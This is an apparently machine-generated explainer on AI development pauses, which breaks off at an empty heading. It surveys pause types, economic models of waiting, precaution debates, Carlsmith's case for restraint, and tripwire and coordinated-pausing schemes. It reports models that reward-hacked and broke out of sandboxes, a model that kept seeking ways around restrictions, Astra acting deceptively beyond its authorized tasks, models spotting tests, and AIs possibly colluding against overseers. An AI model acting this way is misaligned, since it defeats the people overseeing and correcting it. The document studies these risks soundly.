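# When to pause AI development because the risks are not yet understood

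## What does pausing AI development mean?

Pausing AI development means stopping a stated part of the work on an AI system, either for a set time or until some condition is met. The part may be training, testing, use by the developer's own staff, or release to the public. Proposals for a pause concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Supporters worry that each new model may bring dangers nobody can yet measure, such as the ability to break into computer networks or to help a novice make a biological weapon.

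People use the word "pause" for both a worldwide ban and a two-week stop to one kind of training at one company. In 2023, the debate was largely about whether governments should ban systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had each halted parts of their own work after models gained access to outside computer systems during testing. An argument for or against pausing is therefore hard to judge without knowing which work would stop and what would allow it to resume.

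### Where the work can stop

Developers build a frontier model in stages, which overlap in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages, including pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad general knowledge. Halting development at this stage would prevent larger base models but leave developers free to improve the ones they already have. According to the *Report*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer. A ban on large pre-training runs alone would therefore probably slow progress less today than it would have in 2023.

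After pre-training, developers refine a model with methods such as reinforcement learning (RL). In RL the model learns by trial and error, as the developer rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may depend on human preferences or on an automatic check, for instance of the answer to a mathematical problem. A model may also learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that it could cheat on, to study the effects of reward hacking. In later simulations the model tended to break out of its sandbox (a sealed computing environment) and attack other systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to that degree in the same simulations.

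RL is therefore a natural place for a partial halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week stop to RL on the company's latest models while other work continued, and Anthropic halted only its riskier RL exercises. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in principle, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. But when only RL stops, the partly trained model still exists and staff may still use it. Developers can also continue pre-training its successor, so that RL later resumes on a stronger base.

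Developers alternate between training a model and testing it until the results satisfy them. They learn what they have built through tests, but some tests are themselves hazardous. To measure a model's full skill at cyberattack, evaluators test it many thousands of times with reduced safeguards, the measures that limit harm from a model, such as security, monitoring and refusal of dangerous requests. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests of unreleased models for a while in 2026 for this reason. If a developer stops testing but continues training, it knows less about the resulting model.

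The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's employees and systems use the model for practical work. The developer then releases the model, usually by offering access through a website or a programming interface. Some developers instead publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download.

Halting only a model's release does not address the risks it poses before then, when outsiders may not know that it exists. Public debate tends to focus on release by analogy with products such as cars, which need crash tests only before sale because the tests protect buyers. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that the analogy fails, because a powerful model can harm outsiders before any of them has used it. Thieves could steal the weights, an employee could secretly misuse the model,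 or the model itself could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to computers outside the company's control.

Developers had partly accepted this point before 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" level of dangerous ability, and during development too for those that reach "Critical", whether or not the company plans to release them. The British government's AI Security Institute likewise observed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

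Halts also differ in how much danger they remove. Withdrawing a model from its public interface ends misuse by customers, and barring staff from the model ends misuse by staff. Stopping a training run leaves the existing weights in place, where a thief could still take them, which is why METR considers training much less reversible than use. Release is also irreversible if the developer has published the weights, since nobody can recall them. A halt therefore removes the most risk before the weights exist, which is also when the developer knows least about the model.

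### Kinds of pause, and some alternatives

An unconditional pause starts on a set date or at a fixed limit, regardless of how models perform on tests. It could be a temporary ban on training any model with more than a certain amount of computing power. That limit would have to fall over time, because better methods let developers achieve more with the same chips. A permanent pause would also have to restrict research on training methods and chips, or else rely on increasingly close surveillance of who is computing what.

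A conditional pause begins only when a condition agreed in advance is met, typically that a model shows some dangerous ability in a test. For example, a rule might cover a model's ability to copy itself to new computers and keep running there without help. Developers would halt once a model could complete 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability, and would resume only after showing good evidence that the danger would not arise. Several companies have made promises of this general kind. According to METR's survey of their policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, they usually include a commitment to halt development if worrying abilities appear before the measures to contain them are ready.

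Much of the case for the conditional version is about timing. A pause that starts later gives safety researchers stronger models to study. By then there may also be clearer evidence of danger, which could make companies and governments willing to pause for longer. Nobody has to give up work already under way, and few people object to the principle of not building very dangerous systems. The unconditional version is simpler. Advocates can explain it in five words, companies would find it harder to game, and it is less likely to start too late.

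The importance of that last advantage depends on the tests. If a model would meet the condition for pausing well before it became a serious threat, the pause is less likely to start too late. But if the condition depends on testing a trained model, the model's weights will already exist when the pause begins and could be stolen. For this reason, METR wants developers to test earlier and to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it. Both kinds of pause also face the objections that progress may build up and arrive in one jump afterwards, and that less careful rivals may use the time to catch up. These objections are stronger against an early, unconditional pause than against a later one with a clear purpose.

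The main alternative to pausing is "iterative deployment", in which developers go ahead by default and learn through gradual release. The developer gives a model to a limited group, watches for harm, fixes what it finds, and then widens access or withdraws it. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI defends this practice by arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so some faults will show up only in use. People have handled many other technologies this way, and it is safer than releasing a model widely at once. However, it assumes that the first harms will be noticeable and small enough to recover from. A conditional pause does not rely on that assumption above a certain level of danger. A developer can combine the two approaches by releasing gradually below that level and halting when it is reached.

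Withholding a finished model is a narrower step than any of these. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform. Development did not stop. OpenAI hoped to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model and to build later versions from it, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

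Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. The frontier companies settled on the word in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called it the "more anodyne" term and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. In the same article, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes pacing as labs taking "enough time", rather than a fixed period, to meet a reasonable standard of safety, by choice or because they must.

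In August 2026 Anthropic distinguished pacing inside one company from pacing across the field. Inside a company, pacing means a series of decisions that put safety before speed when the two conflict. For example, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped building most new features. Across the field, pacing means arrangements that keep competition from driving companies to lower their standards. Industry and government have to coordinate these arrangements, and outsiders must be able to verify compliance.

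A company can start pacing its own AI development whenever its managers choose, but there was no mechanism for pacing the whole field when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to do so, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that this let people sign if they wanted the option of slowing down but doubted that it was time to use it. By December, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was proposing principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), they include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which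 AI systems design and build their own successors with little human involvement.

### What a developer may not know

People on every side of this debate use the phrase "unknown risk" for at least three kinds of ignorance. The first is that a developer may not know what a model can do. Tests can miss an ability that a model has, so they are better at showing that a danger exists than at ruling it out. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It could not confirm this or, as Axios reported, rule it out.

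Even with a full list of a model's abilities, a developer may not know how the model will behave. This is the question of alignment, or how far a model does what its developers and users intend. OpenAI encountered this problem during limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, which the company's existing tests had not captured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

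The remaining uncertainty is whether safeguards will hold. After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. That configuration was wrong in an outside partner's environment, so the models had an open internet connection and did not need to break out to use it. Measuring the models' skill more accurately would not have revealed the fault.

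A rule that deals with one of these gaps can easily miss another. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its conduct, which a test of ability alone would not have flagged, and a well-behaved model with weak security around it is still worth stealing. Developers and their critics have proposed several rules of thumb for acting before the gaps close:

- Stop at a threshold: halt when a test shows that a model has reached a level of dangerous ability set in advance.
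- Assume the danger until it is ruled out: treat a model as having a dangerous ability unless good evidence shows that it does not.
- Explore before releasing: find out the most a model can do while few people have access to it.
- Stop after an unexplained incident: when a model does something harmful and nobody can say why, halt the work concerned until someone can.
- Save delay for when it matters most: if a developer can afford only so much lost time, spend it on the models that pose the greatest danger.

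## Why is not knowing the risk a reason to wait?

All of these rules treat ignorance as a reason to hold back. Economists showed in the 1970s that this can be right when a step is irreversible and better information is on its way. In that case, a developer who is unsure about a model can be wrong to go ahead even if the expected gains outweigh the expected losses.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area or leave it wild. Someone who leaves it wild this year can still build on it next year, after learning more about what it is worth, but someone who builds now cannot get the wilderness back. Keeping both options open therefore has a value of its own, which a comparison of average gains and losses leaves out. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the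 same year, similarly showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often. Neither result requires the decision-maker to dislike risk.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which nobody can take back afterwards. With illustrative figures, there is a 95% chance that the model is safe and publication brings a gain of 100, and a 5% chance that it is dangerous and publication brings a loss of 1,000. Waiting reduces the gain to 90 because the benefits arrive later.

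| Choice | Model is safe (95%) | Model is dangerous (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 100 | −1,000 | 45 |
| Wait, learn the truth, publish only if safe | 90 | 0 | 85.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, publish anyway | 90 | −1,000 | 35.5 |

Publishing now is worth 45 on average, so a developer who could never learn more should publish. If a delay would reveal whether the model is dangerous, waiting is worth nearly twice as much. The delay lowers the average gain by 9.5 (10 in the 95% of cases where there is a gain), but finding out whether the model is dangerous avoids an average loss of 50 (5% of 1,000). A developer who might learn nothing from the delay should therefore wait only if the chance of learning is above 19% (9.5 divided by 50).

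The same 19% threshold applies to an imperfect test. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but finds a real danger only one time in five. Waiting for the result would be worth 45.5, slightly more than publishing at once. A test that misses most dangers can still justify a delay if the delay does little harm and the possible loss is large.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the harm is irreversible. If the developer could withdraw the model and repair most of the damage, reducing the loss to 100, publishing now would be worth 90. That is more than the value of even a delay that was certain to reveal the truth. The argument for waiting is therefore stronger for publishing weights than for offering a model through an interface that the developer can switch off.

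The developer must also learn something during the delay. A company that stops for six months without running new tests or safety research ends up with 35.5, worse than if it had gone ahead. Finally, the delay must not reduce the gain too much. If it cut the gain to 70 instead of 90, the chance of learning would have to exceed 57% for waiting to be the better choice.

The case for waiting also depends heavily on the 5% chance of danger. If that chance were below about 1%, waiting would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to settle the question. People who disagree about pausing often disagree about this probability, which nobody can yet measure.

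### When the risk shows only in use

The example assumes that a developer can learn by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a similar assumption about society as a whole. In their economic model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Some sectors that had switched would then be unable to go back, and a more capable technology would do more damage.

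Society learns about this danger only as time passes, and each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20% chance of a coming disaster that would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 quiet years, the chance falls to about 8%. The best policy is to begin with the sectors where the damage would be smallest, spread slowly at first, and speed up as confidence grows. If half of the sectors that switch cannot go back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years for a technology that improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years for one that improves by 3.8%.

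In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, because the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This result holds only where the damage would outweigh the benefits. They also find that companies left to themselves adopt too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. However, their model delays only the use of the technology, which keeps improving at the same rate while sectors wait, so it supports slow deployment more directly than it supports a halt to training.

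The economist Joshua Gans questions the assumption that time alone is enough to learn about AI's harms. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls learning with time alone "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harm appears only when people use AI and is easier to notice as use spreads. Economic Policy's summary of his work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples.

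Gans's model has two periods. In each period that people use AI, it brings a benefit and, if it is harmful, a larger damage. If, for illustration, the benefit is 1, the damage is 3 and the chance of harm is 35%, one period of full use loses 0.05 on average, so a planner who could learn nothing would not start. But full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful. If the planner can reverse the decision, use continues into the second period only in the 65% of cases where AI is harmless, and the average gain over both periods is 0.60.

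If the planner cannot reverse the decision, any harm continues into the second period and full use loses 0.10 on average. Starting at half scale gains 0.10 on average, because it may reveal the harm and it limits how much adoption the planner cannot undo. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best rate of adoption in the first period. An "optimist" is a planner who would adopt AI even without learning anything, and a "pessimist" is one who would not.

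| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist |
| In the lab or with time | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans favours small experiments over a pause, while the damage can still be limited. Some evidence suggests that tests alone can miss the kind of harm he has in mind. The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

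Gans's argument is much weaker for catastrophes, which he mostly sets aside. A trial is useful only if people survive the first failure and can still act on what they learned. Developers can also study some of the most dangerous abilities without releasing a model, for instance by testing whether the model can break into a computer network. But they can only test trained models, so a halt to all training would stop this kind of learning too, unless researchers could learn enough from existing models.

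Another economist, Charles Jones, leaves out learning and asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much risk is worth taking. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of human extinction. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, as in what economists call logarithmic utility, the best choice is to run AI for 40 years. Survivors would then be 55 times richer, but there is a one-in-three chance that humanity would be extinct. If it loses value faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when consumption would have risen by 57% and the total risk of extinction would have been 4%.

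Jones finds that in either case it is best not to start at all if the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%. He made up both percentages, and nobody can currently tell which is closer to the truth. Under logarithmic utility, the best choice could therefore be 40 years of AI or none, so information that narrowed the range would be extremely valuable. Jones notes that it may be best to delay for as long as the risk can still be lowered.

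### Precaution and the evidence dilemma

Environmental law deals with uncertainty through the precautionary principle. Under the mild version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Stronger versions place the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The rule that a model is assumed dangerous until someone shows otherwise belongs with these stronger versions.

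The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. A regulator who holds back a drug until its makers prove it safe leaves patients exposed to the disease. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Every option carries risks, so the principle seems to give guidance only when people notice some risks and overlook others. Pausing AI could likewise delay a medical treatment or a better defence against cyberattacks.

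Sunstein still accepts a narrower form of precaution against catastrophes, as long as people also weigh its downsides. The value-of-waiting argument meets his objection in the same way, because its calculation includes the downsides of delay. The calculation can favor going ahead, as it does in the example when the chance of learning is below 19%.

Governments face a related problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities grow quickly, while evidence about the risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Waiting in this dilemma means delaying rules for AI, whereas in the argument for a pause it means delaying AI development.

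Rules written early can become outdated. For example, legal thresholds based on the computing power used in training may miss newer gains made after pre-training. But major legislation usually takes years, while the best models improve noticeably from month to month, so a government that starts only when the evidence is clear may finish much too late.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why evidence about AI's risks is slow to arrive. Researchers cannot reliably explain why a model produces a particular output. Developers know things about their models' training and test results that they do not publish. They also have less reason to study harms that fall on other people. A pause would give researchers more time to work on explanations, but it would not make a company publish its test results. How much researchers learn during a pause therefore depends partly on what developers have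 to disclose.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stated the same dilemma in its July 2026 *Preliminary Report*, warning that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two bodies' agreement is not entirely independent.

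One response is to treat risks differently according to their severity and how soon they might arise. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind concedes that early precautions are more likely to backfire because they rest on limited evidence, but it rejects "observe and mitigate" for severe harms. It would defer work on risks that require abilities not yet foreseeable, since safeguards are easier to design once developers know how an ability will arise. Deferring this work is safe only if safety research keeps up with AI development and someone notices the danger before it arrives.

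Another response is to gather evidence sooner. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding too much proof before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks. They note that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They want the first AI rules to help people identify and study the risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly recommends mechanisms that produce evidence frequently. Such rules are cheaper than a pause and easier to change if they prove mistaken, but they do not settle what a developer should do with a worrying model before the evidence is in.

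### The case against waiting

About 60 million people, roughly 0.75% of the world's population, die each year. If advanced AI led to cures for major diseases, some of the people who die during a delay would otherwise have lived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues on this basis that only a fairly short slowdown would serve the interests of people alive today.

Longer lives also make a large difference in Jones's calculations. In a second version of his model, the whole extinction risk comes at once, when people adopt AI. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, faster growth alone justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Extra consumption matters less as people get richer, but extra years of life do not lose value in this way. Jones adds that poor people have more to gain from higher consumption and so would accept more risk for it.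 Poor people, who have little say in the decision, may therefore lose the most from a delay.

Rules can do harm before they take effect. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo on medical implants, which found that patenting fell by 35% after it became possible that the makers' legal liability would be extended. He argues that uncertainty about regulation could discourage useful work on AI in the same way. But patents are only a rough measure of benefits to patients, and a short pause with clear conditions might create less uncertainty than an open-ended dispute over liability.

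The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to restraint for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that policy should put resilience first, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan defended this view in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, where he argued that many safety measures make the world more fragile. He thinks that if weak models spread first, people can build defences against small versions of a problem and improve them as models get stronger. But if restraint holds for years and then fails, society has to face a very strong model without having practised on weaker ones.

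To guard against biological weapons, Narayanan would rather control the other things an attacker needs, for instance by screening orders for materials and checking customers' identities. He called pausing AI "one of the least effective ways" to reduce that risk. He also warned that governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they restricted people's freedom because of speculative dangers.

Cotra then asked Narayanan what he would do if a trial showed that AI could already talk high-school students through making smallpox. He replied that some version of a pause could be warranted if the evidence was compelling and openly available models were not nearly as good. If open models were nearly as good, attackers would have the ability anyway. He would also consider slowing down if AI began to help cyberattackers more than defenders, though in 2025 he saw no sign of this. A model's skill at attack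 does not show which side it helps more, since defenders can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses.

He acknowledged that his view depends on defenders keeping up and on some warning before a disaster. Cotra doubted both. Misaligned AI systems might work together against the people overseeing them, so defenders could not simply rely on some systems to keep others in check. An AI company might also use its models mainly to build better ones, and outsiders would see little of the improvement until very late.

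Resilience reduces the loss. In the earlier example, defences that cut the loss from 1,000 to less than 190 would remove the reason to wait. But they would have to be ready before the developer published the weights, and a delay may be the only way to finish them in time.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes the downsides of delay seriously and still wants the world to be able to slow down. His 2026 essay on "capability restraint" starts from the fact that safety research takes time. He argues that if there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by slowing AI development, then people who accept this but reject slowing down are, in effect, planning to die in those cases.

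Carlsmith is most confident about "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to slow down if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Like Arrow and Fisher, he values keeping an option open. This ability may be worth having even if nobody ever uses it, provided that building it does not take too many resources or create large dangers of its own.

Carlsmith also weighs the harms of a year's delay against its benefits. The average person has a 0.75% chance of dying in that year. He puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would remove both dangers, he thinks the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI enough. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, a reduction of 0.1 percentage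 points is enough, while someone who counts only people alive today needs one closer to 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this each year for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

The same arithmetic counts against very long pauses. If the total risk from misaligned AI is 1%, a delay cannot keep reducing it by 0.75 percentage points a year for two years. Carlsmith therefore criticises people who would keep a pause in place until there is something like a formal proof of safety. Whether to keep pausing should depend on how fast the risk is falling, and a high starting risk alone does not justify an endless delay. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the risk, so Carlsmith's conclusion rests on a judgement that the early gains would be large.

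This calculation is for an ideal pause that everyone obeys and that ends at the right time. Carlsmith concedes that a real one could do harm. He worries most about concentrated power. To enforce a pause across borders, governments might merge AI development into a single project or rely on one country's military dominance, and whoever was in charge could abuse that position. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian states. A badly designed pause could provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer, and progress that built up during the pause could arrive faster than society could adapt. Existing AI might also make biological attacks easier while the pause lasted, which would make each further year of waiting more dangerous.

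Carlsmith doubts that an international pause could last for decades. Governments can monitor chip factories and large data centres, but developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might be slower during a pause, because researchers also need chips for their experiments, or faster if AI took over more of the research.

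Governments could try to stop research on better methods as well, but Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be confident of succeeding would be very frightening in itself. He expects a large coalition could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling chips, and that those years would be the most valuable for alignment research.

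## What should trigger a pause?

A developer who accepts that delay is sometimes worthwhile still has to decide when to stop. Many companies have made if-then commitments of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguards Y in place or stop". To write one, a developer first names a threat, such as a terrorist group releasing an engineered virus. It then works out what a model would have to do to make that threat real, such as guide someone with no training through every stage of the work, and tests its models for that ability.

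The promise places few limits on a company while its models are weak, and staff can use it to work out what to prepare. Protecting a model's weights against skilled thieves takes a lot of planning, so a company that starts only after a positive test will not be ready. According to Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed policies of this kind by December 2024, and 16 companies had said they would write something similar.

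### Safety levels at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 was an early example of a policy with triggers for a pause. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, borrowed from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond that already posed by search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Each level had its own requirements for security and release. If a model reached a level before Anthropic could meet the requirements, the company would have to pause.

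A model can improve while the tests are running, so Anthropic built in a margin. It would test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). It aimed to design the tests so that a model would fail them at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Because this margin was larger than the interval between tests, training could continue during testing. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4, but promised to do so before it trained a level 3 model. In February 2026, it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally.

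OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical. The 2025 version kept only the top two. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High as an ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open unprecedented new routes. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development too. The levels apply to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI's ability to improve itself. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, calls the loss of the lower levels regrettable because they had helped people compare models that were still well short of danger.

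For cyberattack, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general instruction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed a model at this level for the first time. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the training data contained material from the benchmark, so it made a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

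When OpenAI suspected that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level, it paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains. OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient and released the model two days after confirming the level. A threshold of this kind mainly requires safeguards, and work stops only where they are missing.

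The framework is less clear about how strong the safeguards must be. It calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A committee of OpenAI's safety leaders reviews them, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that OpenAI had not said how much assurance it would require and had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities.

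That version is still in force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document on complying with new laws published in May 2026, calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of the company's approach. By August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it had not published a replacement by early December.

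### What makes a good tripwire

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, calls the ability in an if-then commitment a "tripwire". He noted that companies had published their tripwires with little explanation of how they chose them, and proposed five criteria:

- **A plausible threat.** If the model were widely available without special safeguards, it would add to the risks that society already faces.
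- **Safeguards that are hard to build.** If a cheap fix would do, developers should simply apply it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible.
- **Very high damage.** There is a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
- **A testable description.** Evaluators can use it to design a demanding test.
- **Early arrival.** The ability might appear fairly soon.

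Karnofsky suggested six AI capabilities as possible triggers for a pause. Two are advising a novice on how to make a chemical or biological weapon and helping a moderately resourced state make far more damaging ones. Two more are greatly strengthening such a state's cyberattack operations and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws. The last two are making professional persuasion much more cost-effective and automating AI research.

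One of these, the faster discovery of software flaws, can be checked against the criteria using Astra. The threat is plausible, since criminals and governments already pay for unknown flaws. Safeguards are hard to build. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other defences would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. The experts' work on the hardened browser shows that a demanding test is possible. As for timing, OpenAI reported that Astra had reached the Critical level 21 months after Karnofsky published his list.

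The damage is harder to establish, because Karnofsky counts only the harm that remains after people have responded. He doubts that AI-assisted fraud would qualify, since banks might improve their fraud detection after the first cases. Software companies could likewise use a model such as Astra to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Whether losses would pass $10 billion depends partly on how quickly their customers install the fixes, which no test of the model can measure.

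OpenAI's criteria overlap with Karnofsky's. They require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last condition reflects the argument for waiting when a step is irreversible. The two lists differ on persuasion, which OpenAI moved out of its framework in 2025 and now handles through rules on how its models behave and how customers may use them.

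Karnofsky would pair each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, so developers would mostly rely on cheaper tests of skills that a model needs to pass it. Failing one of those is good evidence that the model is still safe in this respect. A model that passes the limit eval might still be unable to help with a real attack, but nobody would have a practical way to find out. Karnofsky thinks developers should then assume a strong possibility that it can help.

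### Coordinated pausing

When one company discovers a dangerous ability, its rivals may be close to building it too. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) extends the if-then commitment to all frontier developers, in five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models.
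3. Other developers learn of the result and stop work on similar models too.
4. During the pause, the developer secures the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

Developers would pause training, restrict access to similar models that customers were already using, and stop publishing research that could help others build such models. Nobody can restrict access to published weights, so Alaga and Schuett also want participating developers not to publish the weights of frontier models.

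They leave two important definitions open. One is how badly a model must do in the tests to count as failing. The bar has to be high enough to keep pauses rare, but low enough to catch dangerous models. The other is which models count as similar, which might depend on their design, size, training data or computing power. A narrow definition would let a rival carry on with almost the same model, while a broad one could stop much of the industry because of one company's result.

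There are four versions of the scheme, from voluntary to legally required:

| Version | Why developers would pause | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A developer can skip the tests or hide the results |
| Agreement | They have promised one another to pause under set conditions | Competition law may forbid rivals to hold back together |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all pause if any model fails | It covers only developers that sign up |
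| Law | They must run tests, and pause if these reveal a dangerous ability | A country's law may not reach foreign developers |

Alaga and Schuett consider competition law an especially serious obstacle, and suggest that passing warnings through a third party could avoid some of the problem. They also cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", though it is harder to agree on which capabilities are dangerous enough.

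### Triggers that need no list of dangers

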